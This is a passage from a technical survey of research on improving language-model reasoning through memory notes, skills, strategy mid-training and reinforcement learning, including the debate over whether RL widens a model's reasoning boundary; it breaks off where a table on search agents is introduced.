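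The cards changed accuracy only slightly in mathematics, where three of the four models already solved nearly everything. The savings in tokens look more impressive, but they may not all have come from the cards, because the standard mathematics prompt for Doubao also set a limit on tokens, and the one for GPT-OSS asked for drafts of at most five words per step. In a separate test on 1,000 mathematics problems, adding a card to a newer Doubao model left its average output at 2,240 tokens, and accuracy slipped from 95.9% to 95.5%.

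In a controlled test on 500 problems, cards from a small library lowered GPT-OSS's accuracy. The model solved 90.6% with no help, 87.2% with a raw example in place of a card and 85.2% with cards from a library of 2,500. Only the two largest libraries improved on the unaided score. Accuracy was 90.8% with 60,000 cards and 91.2% with the full 93,000, which is three more problems than with no help. A small library is less likely to contain a card that fits the problem, and the search returned its closest match even when none fit.

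### Learning from several attempts

When notes come from a single solution, it is hard to tell which parts of the solution mattered. *Group relative policy optimization*, a common training algorithm, deals with this by comparing several attempts at the same problem. *Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025), by a team at Tencent, also compares attempts, but writes notes instead of adjusting the model's weights.

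The model makes five attempts at each of 100 practice problems. If some succeed and some fail, it summarizes all five, explains the difference and writes a short lesson. It can then add the lesson to its notes, or revise or delete an existing one. Three passes through the problems cost about $18. They raised the score of DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, which had a tool for running code, from 80.0% to 82.7% on AIME 2024 and from 67.9% to 73.3% on AIME 2025. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so the larger gain is fewer than two problems, though the scores are averages over 32 runs.

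In one variant of the method, the model wrote the same number of notes without attempting any problems, and its 2025 score was 67.3%, slightly worse than with no notes. Lessons from single attempts raised the score to 69.3%, and lessons from groups of attempts, written without seeing the correct answers, raised it to 68.9%. The useful content evidently came from comparing attempts whose results the model knew.

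The paper also compares its $18 cost with the $10,000 or more that other teams spent on reinforcement learning for models with 32 billion parameters. That comparison mostly reflects the size of DeepSeek's model, which has 671 billion parameters and outscored the trained models even without notes. At a similar size, notes look much weaker. They raised Qwen3-32B from 29.1% to 33.5% on the 2024 AIME, while one of the training methods, costing about $10,000, raised Qwen2.5-32B from 29.6% to 67.0%. On a web-search test, notes lowered QwQ-32B's pass@1 from 27.5% to 25.5%.

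In *ReasoningBank*, Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025) used notes with agents, which are models that use software to complete tasks over many steps. After each task, the agent judges whether it succeeded without seeing the right answer, then adds notes on what worked or what to avoid. On WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, this raised the success rates of three models by 8.3, 7.2 and 4.6 percentage points and reduced the number of steps the agents needed.

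Extra attempts don't explain this gain. Without notes, Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded on 39.0% of the shopping tasks. Taking the best of five attempts raised that to 42.2%, while notes with a single attempt raised it to 49.7%. Notes on successes alone gave 46.5%, so including failures added 3.2 points. The agent judged its own success correctly only 72.7% of the time, but simulated judges with up to 90% accuracy led to similar results.

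It is less clear how general the notes were. Most WebArena tasks involve a single site, and an agent that has learned how a shopping site works will do better at the next shopping task. On the 29 tasks that span several sites, two of the three models solved one more task with notes than without, and the other solved two more. On Mind2Web, a test with unfamiliar kinds of website, Gemini 2.5 Flash took the correct action 36.6% of the time with notes, up from 31.9% without them, but completed only 1.6% of the tasks, up from 1.0%.

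### Notes that get worse with use

An agent that runs for months can't keep adding notes forever, so many systems have a model rewrite the notes as they grow. A rewrite can cut so much that the agent performs much worse. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that scored 66.7% with 18,282 tokens of notes. At the next update, the model condensed the notes to 122 tokens, and the score fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored with no notes.

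To fix this, they stored notes as separate items, each with a count of how often it had helped or hurt. One component solves problems, another draws lessons, and a third proposes small additions that ordinary software merges into the list. This beat other ways of improving a model's instructions by an average of 10.6% on agent tasks and 8.6% on financial ones. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) also lets the procedure for writing notes change. It reached higher accuracy on its practice problems with about a fifth as many attempts.

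Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* that gradually rewriting notes does damage even without a sudden collapse. They used ARC-AGI puzzles, which require inferring a rule from examples of colored grids. GPT-5.4 had solved 19 of these puzzles without notes. It then wrote and repeatedly revised notes on the same 19, with access to the correct solutions, and afterward could solve only a little over half of them.

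Choosing puzzles the model had already solved exaggerates the drop, because some of those successes were lucky. The researchers therefore did a larger test of 33 puzzles, with ten runs. Average accuracy fell from 58.5% without notes to 38.5% after ten rounds of revision, and 13 of the 33 puzzles went unsolved in every run. When the model instead wrote its notes on the original 19 puzzles in one go, it still solved them all.

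Another experiment identified the faulty part of the process by having GPT-5.4 work through the same stream of puzzles under different rules for updating its notes.

| How the system handles its notes | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrites existing notes at each update | 43.2% |
| Only adds notes, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Adds and deletes notes but never edits them | 64.0% |
| Only adds notes, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
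| Keeps the raw solutions and writes no notes | 76.6% |

Each rewrite can lose details, and errors in old notes influence the new ones. Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that the model also combined lessons from tasks that had little in common, dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied, and wrote notes that fitted only its examples when those examples were too similar. In one online-shopping test, removing a single note improved the success rate because the note had led the agent to keep clicking "next" instead of buying the item.

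More capable models had the same problem. Four recent models managed their own notes over 400 steps and could edit or delete them freely. GPT-5.5 rose from 78% without notes to a peak of 80%, then fell to 68%. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58%, then fell to 48%, still above its score without notes. The other two lost all their gains.

Raw records often worked better than notes. On a set of simulated household tasks, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded 54% of the time without memory, 90% with full records of earlier attempts, and between 58% and 85% with notes written by four different methods. But records keep growing, and they don't suit every task. In Zhao and colleagues' mathematics test, raw examples lowered GPT-OSS's accuracy. Zhang, Lin and colleagues recommend keeping the records as evidence and letting the agent decide when a general lesson is worth writing.

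Other studies from 2026 found that a correct note can still mislead a model. In *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026), lessons often helped on similar tasks but did harm on tasks that only looked similar. Some of the harmful lessons stated a valid rule too broadly, and narrowing their scope kept much of the benefit. The rewriting study had the same problem, because knowing a method is of little use without knowing where it applies.

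A note can also go out of date. *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) gave small models an old note that contradicted a reliable tool. The models followed the note often enough to do worse than with no memory, and making the note look newer increased the harm for the larger ones. Agents also often ignore notes that are correct and current. In *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the agent did this in 25 of the 55 difficult cases where the right fact was among the retrieved notes. Notes can affect safety as well. *MemEvoBench* (2026) reports that agents that remember only the successes of a risky action may underestimate the risk.

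### Expert advice and large libraries

Notes written by models are unreliable, so a natural comparison is with notes written by experts. Developers already share packages called skills, which contain written instructions and sometimes templates or scripts. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested skills on 87 professional tasks with 18 combinations of model and software. Expert-written skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. The gain was largest in natural science, at 28.8 percentage points, and smallest in mathematics and operations research, at 9.7. Li and colleagues suggest that skills help most where a model's training covered the specialized procedures poorly, so much of the benefit may come from knowledge rather than strategy. They also rejected candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, which raises the average gain.

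Three agents also wrote their own skills before starting each task, and did 8.1 to 11.5 points worse than with no skills. Sometimes an agent never opened the skill it had written, and sometimes it had confidently written incorrect instructions. This agrees with the Tencent result that notes written without practice don't help. But a model can write good skills if it has a way to improve them. *Skill∞* (2026) starts from a generic skill and optimizes it automatically. On the same benchmark it reached 60.7%, compared with 56.4% for human-written skills, 45.5% for no skills and 42.9% for skills the agent wrote for itself without optimization.

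In these tests an agent had only a few relevant skills to consider. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) tested a more realistic choice, using a collection of 34,000 skills. Success rates were highest when the agent was told to load the right skills. They fell substantially when it had to decide whether to load them, and also when irrelevant skills were mixed in with the right ones. A larger library is more likely to contain the right advice, but *SkillJuror* (2026) cites work by Song and colleagues in which agents with large libraries failed because they picked the wrong skill, not only because the extra text distracted them.

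## Experiments that train a model to use strategies

A strategy note helps only if the system retrieves it and the model follows it. Training can make a strategy part of the model's ordinary behavior, so the system doesn't have to retrieve anything. But training also makes it harder to tell whether the strategy itself caused an improvement. A model trained on examples of good strategy has usually also seen more text and used more computing time than the model it is compared with, and a stronger model may have written the examples.

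### Sixty-four approaches to a word problem

RRV, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models*, tested Pólya's list directly. Mid-training is an extra round of training between a model's original training on general text and its reinforcement learning. They used Llama 3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta with 3 billion parameters, and proceeded in five steps:

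1. They turned Pólya's dictionary into 64 short instructions, each with four worked examples.
2. For each instruction and each of 7,473 grade-school word problems, the model wrote 128 solutions.
3. A program discarded solutions with wrong answers. A second model scored the rest on how well they followed the instruction, and the researchers kept the best one.
4. They fine-tuned the original model on these solutions, which means training it to reproduce them. Separate runs used 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64 solutions per problem.
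5. They applied reinforcement learning on a different set of mathematics problems, rewarding only correct final answers.

In one of the word problems, Natalia sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May. The sample solution for generalization first gives the two-month total as 1.5x, where x is the number of clips sold in April, then sets x to 48 and gets 72. Some of the instructions are hardly strategies. One is to show determination and hope, and its sample solution is the ordinary arithmetic with encouraging remarks added.

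The table gives averages over six sets of harder mathematics problems.

| Approaches per problem | Pass@1 before reinforcement learning | Pass@64 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@64 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mid-training | 11.1% | 46.3% | 16.9% | 44.2% |
| 2 | 10.2% | 47.4% | 17.1% | 43.0% |
| 4 | 10.4% | 47.0% | 17.2% | 44.0% |
| 8 | 10.8% | 46.8% | 16.8% | 44.1% |
| 16 | 11.3% | 47.7% | 18.4% | 48.1% |
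| 32 | 11.5% | 48.0% | 17.3% | 45.2% |
| 64 | 11.5% | 48.2% | 17.9% | 47.6% |

RRV and colleagues report pass@64 gains of 2.26 to 6.55 points over plain reinforcement learning on the six sets, using whichever number of approaches did best on each set. Using the same number on every set, 16 approaches did best, with an average gain of 3.9 points, while 2, 4 and 8 did slightly worse than plain reinforcement learning.

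Much of the 3.9 points comes from avoiding a loss. Plain reinforcement learning improved the model's reliability on a single attempt but lowered its pass@64 by about two points. After mid-training with 16 approaches, the model gained even more on single attempts without losing pass@64, which ended 1.8 points above the untrained model's.

Before reinforcement learning, mid-training did little to improve accuracy on single attempts. A simpler method called STaR, in which the model trains on one of its own correct solutions to each problem, raised average pass@1 to 13.0%, more than mid-training on any number of Pólya's approaches did. But STaR did not change pass@64, and after reinforcement learning it reached 45.7%. RRV and colleagues suspect that the model's original training text already contained most of these approaches, in which case mid-training brought them out rather than taught them.

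### Variety, quantity and computing time

Every fine-tuning run had the same number of steps, but runs with more approaches used larger batches. The model with 64 approaches was therefore trained on 64 times as many solutions as the model with one, and the extra solutions alone might explain its higher scores.

RRV and colleagues checked this by comparing two training sets of 7,408 solutions each. One had a single solution to each of 7,408 problems, and the other had 16 approaches to each of 463 problems. After reinforcement learning, the model trained on the second set did about 7% better in relative terms, and it was ahead at every number of attempts. This is good evidence that variety helps, but the two sets also differed in how the solutions were produced. The single solutions were ordinary correct answers from the base model, while the varied ones came from prompts with worked examples.

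A stronger teacher doesn't explain the gain either. The researchers also fine-tuned the model on 16 solutions per problem from QwQ-32B, a much larger reasoning model. These solutions were less varied, and the resulting model had a lower pass@64 after reinforcement learning.

Writing 128 solutions to each of 7,473 problems under each of 64 instructions produces about 61 million solutions, and the plain reinforcement learning run had no comparable computing budget. So the experiment shows that varied solutions beat the same number of ordinary ones, but it leaves open whether producing them is a better use of computing time than more reinforcement learning.

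The trained models also began to mix approaches, which the fine-tuning data had not shown them how to do. RRV and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to look for Pólya's approaches in one solution to each of the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME. For the model with 16 approaches, the number of solutions that used more than one rose from 7 to 17 after reinforcement learning.

Mixing approaches doesn't guarantee a right answer. In one of the problems, each corner of a regular octagon is colored red or blue at random, and the task is to find the probability that some rotation moves every blue corner to a place that was red. In the example RRV and colleagues print, the trained model restates the problem, splits it into steps and considers a simpler one. It then counts the 70 colorings with exactly four blue corners and answers 70/256. The correct answer is 115/256, because all 93 colorings with three or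 fewer blue corners work, but only 22 of the 70 with four do.

### Why several live approaches keep learning from stalling

RRV and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why mid-training helps. It concerns the model's choice of a single next token in a solution. The model gives each possible token j a score z_j, which it converts into a probability π_j.

Suppose the model picks token y and goes on to finish its solution. The training algorithm computes an advantage A, which is positive if the solution did better than the model's other attempts at the problem and negative if it did worse. With learning rate η, the update changes the scores by

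Δz_j = ηA(1 − π_j) for the chosen token, and Δz_j = −ηAπ_j for every other token

Working out the effect on the probability of y, to a first approximation, gives

Δπ_y ≈ ηA · π_y · [(1 − π_y)² + Σ π_j²]

where the sum runs over all the other tokens. If the model is nearly certain of y, so that π_y = 1 − ε for some small ε, neither term in the brackets can exceed ε², and the change is on the order of ηAε². If N tokens are about equally likely and the rest are negligible, the change is

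Δπ_y ≈ ηA · (1/N) · (1 − 1/N)

When one token has 99% of the probability, a reward or penalty changes that probability by at most about 0.0002 times ηA. When four tokens are equally likely, the change is 0.19 times ηA, about a thousand times as much. A model that almost always starts a problem the same way therefore learns very little from the results of that choice. With more equally likely tokens, the change is smaller (0.06 times ηA for 16 tokens), so one lucky success doesn't make the model abandon the other options.

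A second result is that when an attempt fails and A is negative, y loses probability, nearly all of which goes to the other most likely tokens. If those tokens begin different approaches, a failure with one approach makes the others more likely. RRV and colleagues think this is how the model learns to combine approaches within one solution.

The theorem covers one token and one update, and it applies equally to good and bad approaches. Learning also stalls less completely than the theorem suggests. Suppose the nearly certain model has one alternative with a 1% probability. If the model picks that alternative and succeeds, the same formula gives a change of about 0.02 times ηA, roughly a hundred times the change for the favorite. But the model picks the alternative only once in a hundred attempts, so it learns slowly.

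### Sound behavior with wrong answers

Reinforcement learning can't reward a strategy that the model never tries. To study this, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, gave two 3-billion-parameter models the same reinforcement learning on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with low scores, but Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60% and Llama-3.2-3B only about 30%.

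Before this training, Qwen already checked its results, abandoned failing approaches, set subgoals and worked backward from the target more often than Llama did. To test whether these habits explained the difference in results, the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Countdown attempts that used them, and briefly fine-tuned Llama on those attempts. After the same reinforcement learning, Llama did as well as Qwen or better.

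The researchers used two control runs to test whether Llama had only learned to write longer answers. They fine-tuned it on attempts with no reasoning in one run, and on attempts with meaningless filler of the same length as the real reasoning in the other. Llama then finished at 30% to 35%, about where it had ended up before. In another run they used only attempts that showed the four habits but got the wrong answer, and Llama did as well as it had with correct attempts.

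These controls rule out length and correct answers as explanations, but Claude is a much stronger model than Llama, and Llama could have learned other useful things from its writing. Gandhi and colleagues therefore built two training sets of 8.3 million tokens each from ordinary mathematical web pages, one from pages that showed the four habits and one from pages that mostly didn't. They used the same model to rewrite both sets in the same format. Llama matched Qwen after training on the first set and improved little after training on the second. Of the experiments described here, this one best separates the effect of strategy from the effects of the amount and format of the data. The pages may still have differed in other ways, such as how hard the mathematics was.

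RRV and colleagues got the opposite result when they fine-tuned Llama on solutions that followed Pólya's approaches to incorrect answers. After reinforcement learning, these models scored below models trained with reinforcement learning alone on all six sets of problems, and adding more approaches didn't help. The difference between the tasks may explain the conflict. A failed Countdown attempt can consist entirely of correct arithmetic that misses the target, while a wrong solution to a word problem normally contains an error, which the model then learns along with the approach.

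The training task also affects which habits last. When Llama started with all four habits, reinforcement learning on Countdown strengthened checking and backtracking but weakened subgoal setting and working backward.

### Training one model to advise another

A model can have many strategies and still choose badly, as GPT-4o did when it picked rewrites without a record of what had worked. *RLAD* (Qu, Singh and colleagues, 2025) trains the skill of choosing a strategy. One model reads a problem and writes an abstraction, a short description of a procedure or fact that might help. A second model reads the problem and the abstraction and writes a solution.

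For a problem about sets of divisors of 2025 whose least common multiple is 2025, the first model suggested describing each divisor by its exponents of 3 and 5. Since 2025 = 3⁴ × 5², the set needs at least one divisor where the exponent of 3 is 4, and at least one where the exponent of 5 is 2. This suggestion is an auxiliary idea in Pólya's sense, and the solver still has to do the counting.

The solver earns the usual reward for correct answers. The reward for an abstraction z on problem x is the solver's average accuracy when it uses z:

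r(x, z) = E[accuracy of y], with y drawn from π_sol(y | x, z)

This reward could lead the first model to reveal the answer in its abstractions, so another model screens for that. The solver might also learn to ignore the abstractions. To discourage this, Qu and colleagues mixed in problems without an abstraction and gave zero reward for any answer to them.

They used Qwen3-1.7B as the solver and compared it with the same model after ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problems.

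| Problem set | Ordinary reinforcement learning | RLAD, no abstraction | RLAD, average over four abstractions | RLAD, best of four abstractions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 37.9% | 38.0% | 42.5% | 48.3% |
| Hard problems from the DeepScaleR set | 21.7% | 23.5% | 24.8% | 35.5% |
| AMC 2023 | 86.4% | 87.3% | 88.4% | 91.7% |

The last column relies on hindsight, so the fair comparison uses the average over four abstractions, where RLAD leads by 4.5, 3.2 and 1.9 points. RLAD was also slightly ahead without abstractions, so practice with them may have improved the solver's own approach.

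Qu and colleagues then asked how best to divide a fixed number of attempts, m × k, between the number of abstractions (m) and the number of solutions written from each (k). On AIME 2025, adding abstractions helped more than adding solutions per abstraction, especially when the total was large. With equal numbers of solutions, RLAD had a higher pass@k than ordinary reinforcement learning, by 71% to 65% at one total and by 87% to 82% at the largest. Solutions written from the same abstraction resemble each other, so more of them eventually add little, while a new abstraction can lead the solver to a different approach.

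Qu and colleagues began training RLAD's first model by fine-tuning it on abstractions written by o4-mini, a stronger OpenAI model that had seen several attempts at each problem. The ordinary model didn't get this help. Some of o4-mini's abstractions contained facts as well as procedures. But o4-mini improved from 80.4% to 85.8% when it used the trained model's abstractions. A weaker model is unlikely to have supplied many facts that o4-mini lacked, so at least part of that gain probably came from guidance on how to approach the problems.

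The method is also sensitive to how the models are trained. Two simpler versions of the training averaged 36.5% and 37.1% on AIME 2025 with abstractions, lower than ordinary reinforcement learning without abstractions. When Qu and colleagues tried to train one model to both propose and use abstractions, it quickly lost the ability to propose them.

### From mathematics to code and stories

RRV and colleagues tested two of their mid-trained models outside mathematics. After reinforcement learning on programming problems, the models solved 52.3% and 52.8% of a standard set of coding tasks, compared with 51.1% for a model without mid-training. The mid-training used only arithmetic problems, so the gain may reflect some transfer, but it is small.

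They also tested models that had practised only on mathematics on reasoning about stories. On murder mysteries, the model with 64 approaches scored 57.4% and the model trained with plain reinforcement learning scored 53.2%. The two did not clearly differ on questions about where characters would look for objects. On assigning people to teams, the model with 64 approaches scored 38.6% and the plain model 23.5%. That last gap is less impressive than it looks, because guessing among the three options would score about 33%, and the plain model may have been failing to give usable answers.

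### From games and puzzles to mathematics

Training on games allows a stricter test of transfer, because the training under study can exclude mathematics problems. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models to play tic-tac-toe, a three-card form of poker and a simple negotiation game against themselves, with a reward for winning. They then measured the models' average scores on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on 25,000 games played by a stronger model.

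| Model | Before | After imitating expert games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

For the two Qwen models, imitation produced more than half of the gain, so most of it did not require self-play. The choice of opponent still mattered, since training collapsed against one that moved at random, while training against a fixed model helped at first and then leveled off.

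Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 look for specific habits in the models' reasoning. Late in training, the models split problems into cases in 72% of the games and 71% of the mathematics solutions. They calculated expected values in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions, as one would expect of a more specialized method. The habits became more common as scores rose, but the analysis doesn't show that they caused the improvement.

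The models in the last two rows of the table had already received further training in following instructions or in reasoning, and they gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points. The base models gained 8 to 10 points, but some of that improvement may be what almost any such training would have given them.

In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning separately. They took a 7-billion-parameter model that could already follow instructions, fine-tuned it on a stronger DeepSeek model's solutions to logic puzzles, then applied reinforcement learning on the same kinds of puzzle. On 100 hard olympiad problems, pass@32 rose from 16% to 23% after fine-tuning and to 29% after reinforcement learning, while pass@1 rose from 1.5% to 2.7% and then to 2.8%. On the easier AIME 2025, pass@32 rose from 34.0% to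 73.1% after fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning added only 2.3 points. Most of the transfer therefore came from imitating the stronger model's puzzle solutions.

Reinforcement learning also led the model to write longer chains of calculation and checking on the olympiad problems, but it proposed tentative ideas 70% less often and backtracked 80% less often. A direct approach usually works on a familiar puzzle, so keeping alternatives rarely earned the model more reward. The researchers then added a small bonus for correct solutions that the fine-tuned model would have been unlikely to produce. This restored much of the lost behavior and raised pass@32 to 36%.

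That is seven more problems than without the bonus. However, Maniparambil and colleagues reported the version of the model that did best on mathematics, which may overstate its performance. The evidence for a link to backtracking is also weak, since only 3 of the 24 successful solutions to problems that only the bonus model could solve contained the recovery patterns they were looking for.

In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) trained three copies of Qwen3.5-4B with the same settings, one on 100 games, one on 100 mathematics problems and one on 100 coding problems. On 3,100 reasoning problems of other kinds, the games copy scored 63.5%, the mathematics copy 62.3% and the coding copy 59.0%, compared with 56.0% for the original model. The games copy's lead over the mathematics copy is statistically reliable for these particular models, but repeating the training might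 produce a different order. Equal settings also don't mean equal computing time, because a game can take dozens of turns. And the test included games and grid puzzles, which resemble what the games copy had practised. Results on separate tests of contest mathematics and software engineering were inconclusive.

The largest model trained in these experiments has 8 billion parameters, and stronger starting models tended to benefit less. When RRV and colleagues repeated their mid-training with Qwen2.5-7B, average pass@64 before reinforcement learning fell from 51.4% to 50.5% at best. After reinforcement learning, eight approaches helped on most problem sets, but on one set the model solved 26.9% of the problems in 64 attempts, compared with 27.6% for plain reinforcement learning.

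## Whether reinforcement learning adds strategies or selects existing ones

Reinforcement learning could raise a model's scores by making it use good approaches more often, or by giving it approaches that the base model never had. Researchers have debated this since April 2025, when a Tsinghua University-led group reported that base models, given enough attempts, solve more problems than the same models after reinforcement learning.

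### The case for selection

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained by RL with verifiable rewards. For mathematics, they tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on six problem sets, ranging from grade-school arithmetic to olympiad problems. Base and trained models got the same prompt, with no worked examples.

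The trained models did better on single attempts, but as the number of attempts grew, the base models caught up and then passed them on every benchmark. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. The pattern also held on coding problems, where a model can hardly pass a full set of software tests by luck.

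Average pass@1 can rise while the reasoning boundary shrinks. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 20% of its attempts and another in 1%, and training changes these rates to 80% and 0.05%. Average pass@1 rises from 10.5% to 40%. With 256 attempts, the base and trained models will both almost certainly solve the first problem, but the chance of solving the second drops from 92% to 12%, so average pass@256 falls from 96% to 56%.

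Yue and colleagues concluded that training selects reasoning paths the base model already had. On the 2024 AIME, the problems the trained model could solve were nearly a subset of those the base model could solve. They also measured how well the base model predicted the trained model's answers, using perplexity:

PPL = exp(−(1/T) Σ ln P(y_t | x, y_1, ..., y_{t−1}))

T is the number of tokens in the answer, and a low perplexity means the base model gives those tokens high probability on average. The trained model's answers had low perplexity, in the same range as the base model's most typical answers.

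The perplexity test is weaker than it looks because it used only two problems and could easily miss a decisive new idea. Perplexity averages over all the tokens, so if a 1,000-token solution depends on one token to which the base model gives a probability of one in a million, that token raises the perplexity by only about 1.4%.

Unlike the models trained with reinforcement learning, a Qwen model fine-tuned on solutions by the stronger DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues took this as evidence that a model can learn new reasoning patterns by imitating a stronger one, but not through reinforcement learning of the kind they tested. They left open whether reinforcement learning could add such patterns with much longer training or better exploration.

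### Whether longer training reverses the loss

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, proposed that both sides are right about different stages of training. Their argument uses the same quantities as RRV and colleagues' theorem, but averages over all the tokens v that the model might pick. The expected change in a token's score is then

E[Δz_v] = η · π(v) · [(1 − π(v))A(v) − Σ π(u)A(u)]

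where the sum covers all the other tokens u. The factor π(v) at the front means that a token the model rarely picks hardly changes, however good it is.

Suppose a model can open a solution in three ways. Its main opening leads to a correct answer 60% of the time, a poor one 10% of the time, and a rare one 90% of the time. At first the model uses the main opening in 50% of attempts, the poor one in 49% and the rare one in 1%. The formula then raises the main opening's score about 22 times as fast as the rare one's. Now suppose training has raised the main opening's share to 98%, with the other two at 1% each. Because the main opening now accounts for nearly all attempts, its success rate is barely above the average, and the rare opening's score rises about one and a half times as fast as the main one's.

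On this account, the boundary shrinks while the model exploits what already works, and it can widen later only if the model still sometimes tries the rare opening. If that opening's probability has fallen to 0.01%, a model that makes eight attempts per problem will try it about once in 1,250 problems. Yao and colleagues therefore recommend learning only from answers that do worse than average, which makes failures less likely without concentrating probability on one successful answer. In their tests, this preserved most of the base model's variety, with competitive accuracy.

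Longer training doesn't reliably reach the second stage. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through about 7,500 problems. Between the fifth pass and the last, average pass@1 on two hard test sets rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 dropped from 75.2% to 70.6%.

### Training on the problems a model fails

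Chen and colleagues explain the drop by asking which problems can still affect pass@256. If a model solves a problem with probability p, a small increase in p raises pass@k at the rate

k(1 − p)^(k−1)

Training usually samples eight attempts per problem. One success in eight suggests that the model solves the problem in about 1/8 of its attempts. At that rate, pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds, is within about one part in 10¹⁵ of certainty. More training on such a problem can't meaningfully improve pass@256, but it still concentrates the model on the solutions it already produces most often and can make rare solutions to other problems less likely. Chen and colleagues call this overtraining.

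One experiment tested the idea by updating the model only on problems where its current version had failed all eight attempts. Pass@256 then rose above the base model's on two difficult test sets. Updating only on problems with more successes could lower pass@256, and the drop was larger when the success rate was higher.

Cai, Fang and colleagues point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) that the usual algorithm learns nothing from problems on which every attempt fails, because it subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, leaving zero. Chen and colleagues instead gave every wrong answer a reward of −1 and skipped the subtraction, so each failure made other approaches more likely.

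A model that fails a problem eight times may still be able to solve it. With a 1% success rate per attempt, a model fails all eight attempts 92% of the time, but has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256. The model could therefore probably solve many of the "failed" problems from the start, given enough attempts.

The researchers then built a practical method that gives most of the weight to problems the model still fails. The table compares it with ordinary reinforcement learning.

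| Test set | Base model, pass@1 | New method, pass@1 | Base model, pass@256 | Ordinary training, pass@256 | New method, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5% | 75.6% | 96.2% | 92.0% | 96.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 28.5% | 37.1% | 78.5% | 68.7% | 78.5% |
| Minerva | 24.4% | 37.1% | 80.9% | 72.4% | 81.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4% | 9.9% | 53.3% | 50.0% | 63.3% |

On three of the four sets, the method preserved the base model's boundary while raising single-attempt accuracy. It clearly expanded the boundary only on the AIME, where ten percentage points equals three problems. The results show that the shrinkage Yue and colleagues found is avoidable, but they are weak evidence of new abilities.

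Cai and colleagues got a larger expansion with help from a teacher. In each of three rounds, they found about 20 problems near or beyond a model's boundary, fine-tuned the model on the teacher's solutions, and then applied reinforcement learning. Across five models, average pass@256 ended 9.8 points above the base models', whereas ordinary reinforcement learning left it 0.5 points below. Yue and colleagues had already found that a teacher can widen the boundary, so this result is consistent with both sides' accounts, but it does show that about 20 problems per round may be enough to widen it.

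### Mazes

Shen, Zhi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* that mathematics and coding are the wrong place to look for new abilities, because a base model may have seen thousands of solutions like those in a test, or even the test itself. They instead showed pictures of mazes to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that handles images, and asked it to list the moves from start to goal. They trained it on mazes with solutions of at most five moves and also tested it on mazes with longer solutions.

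| Moves in the solution | Base model, pass@1,024 | Trained model, pass@1 | Trained model, pass@1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69% | 61.1% | 100% |
| 4 | 17% | 29.9% | 100% |
| 5 | 0% | 7.6% | 100% |
| 6 | 0% | 0.5% | 41% |
| 7 | 0% | 0.2% | 14% |
| 8 or more | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In mathematics, more attempts help the base model catch up with the trained model, but here they don't. The trained model also solved some mazes longer than any it was trained on.

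The reward helps explain the difference. Shen and colleagues gave partial credit for each correct move before the first mistake, so the model could learn from attempts that never reached the goal. A reward based only on the final answer would have given the model nothing to learn from on the five-move mazes.

The base model's scores of zero are also much worse than chance. There are 4⁵ = 1,024 possible lists of five moves, so a program that picked five moves at random would solve a five-move maze within 1,024 attempts 63% of the time. The base model may have had some habit that kept it from producing correct answers, and breaking such a habit is a smaller achievement than learning to navigate. But random moves wouldn't explain the trained model's score of 7.6% on a single attempt, or its better routes on some real maps.

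### Agents that search for information

For an agent that uses tools, more attempts may not make up for too few steps within each attempt. To answer "What is the nationality of the director of Film X?", an agent that has to look everything up must find the director's name before it can search for their nationality. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, therefore varied both k, the number of attempts, and T, the number of searches allowed in each.

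They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 200 questions in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by imitating expert searches. The table shows how many of 100 test problems of each kind the models solved at least once in 64 attempts. On the search questions, each attempt allowed up to five searches.

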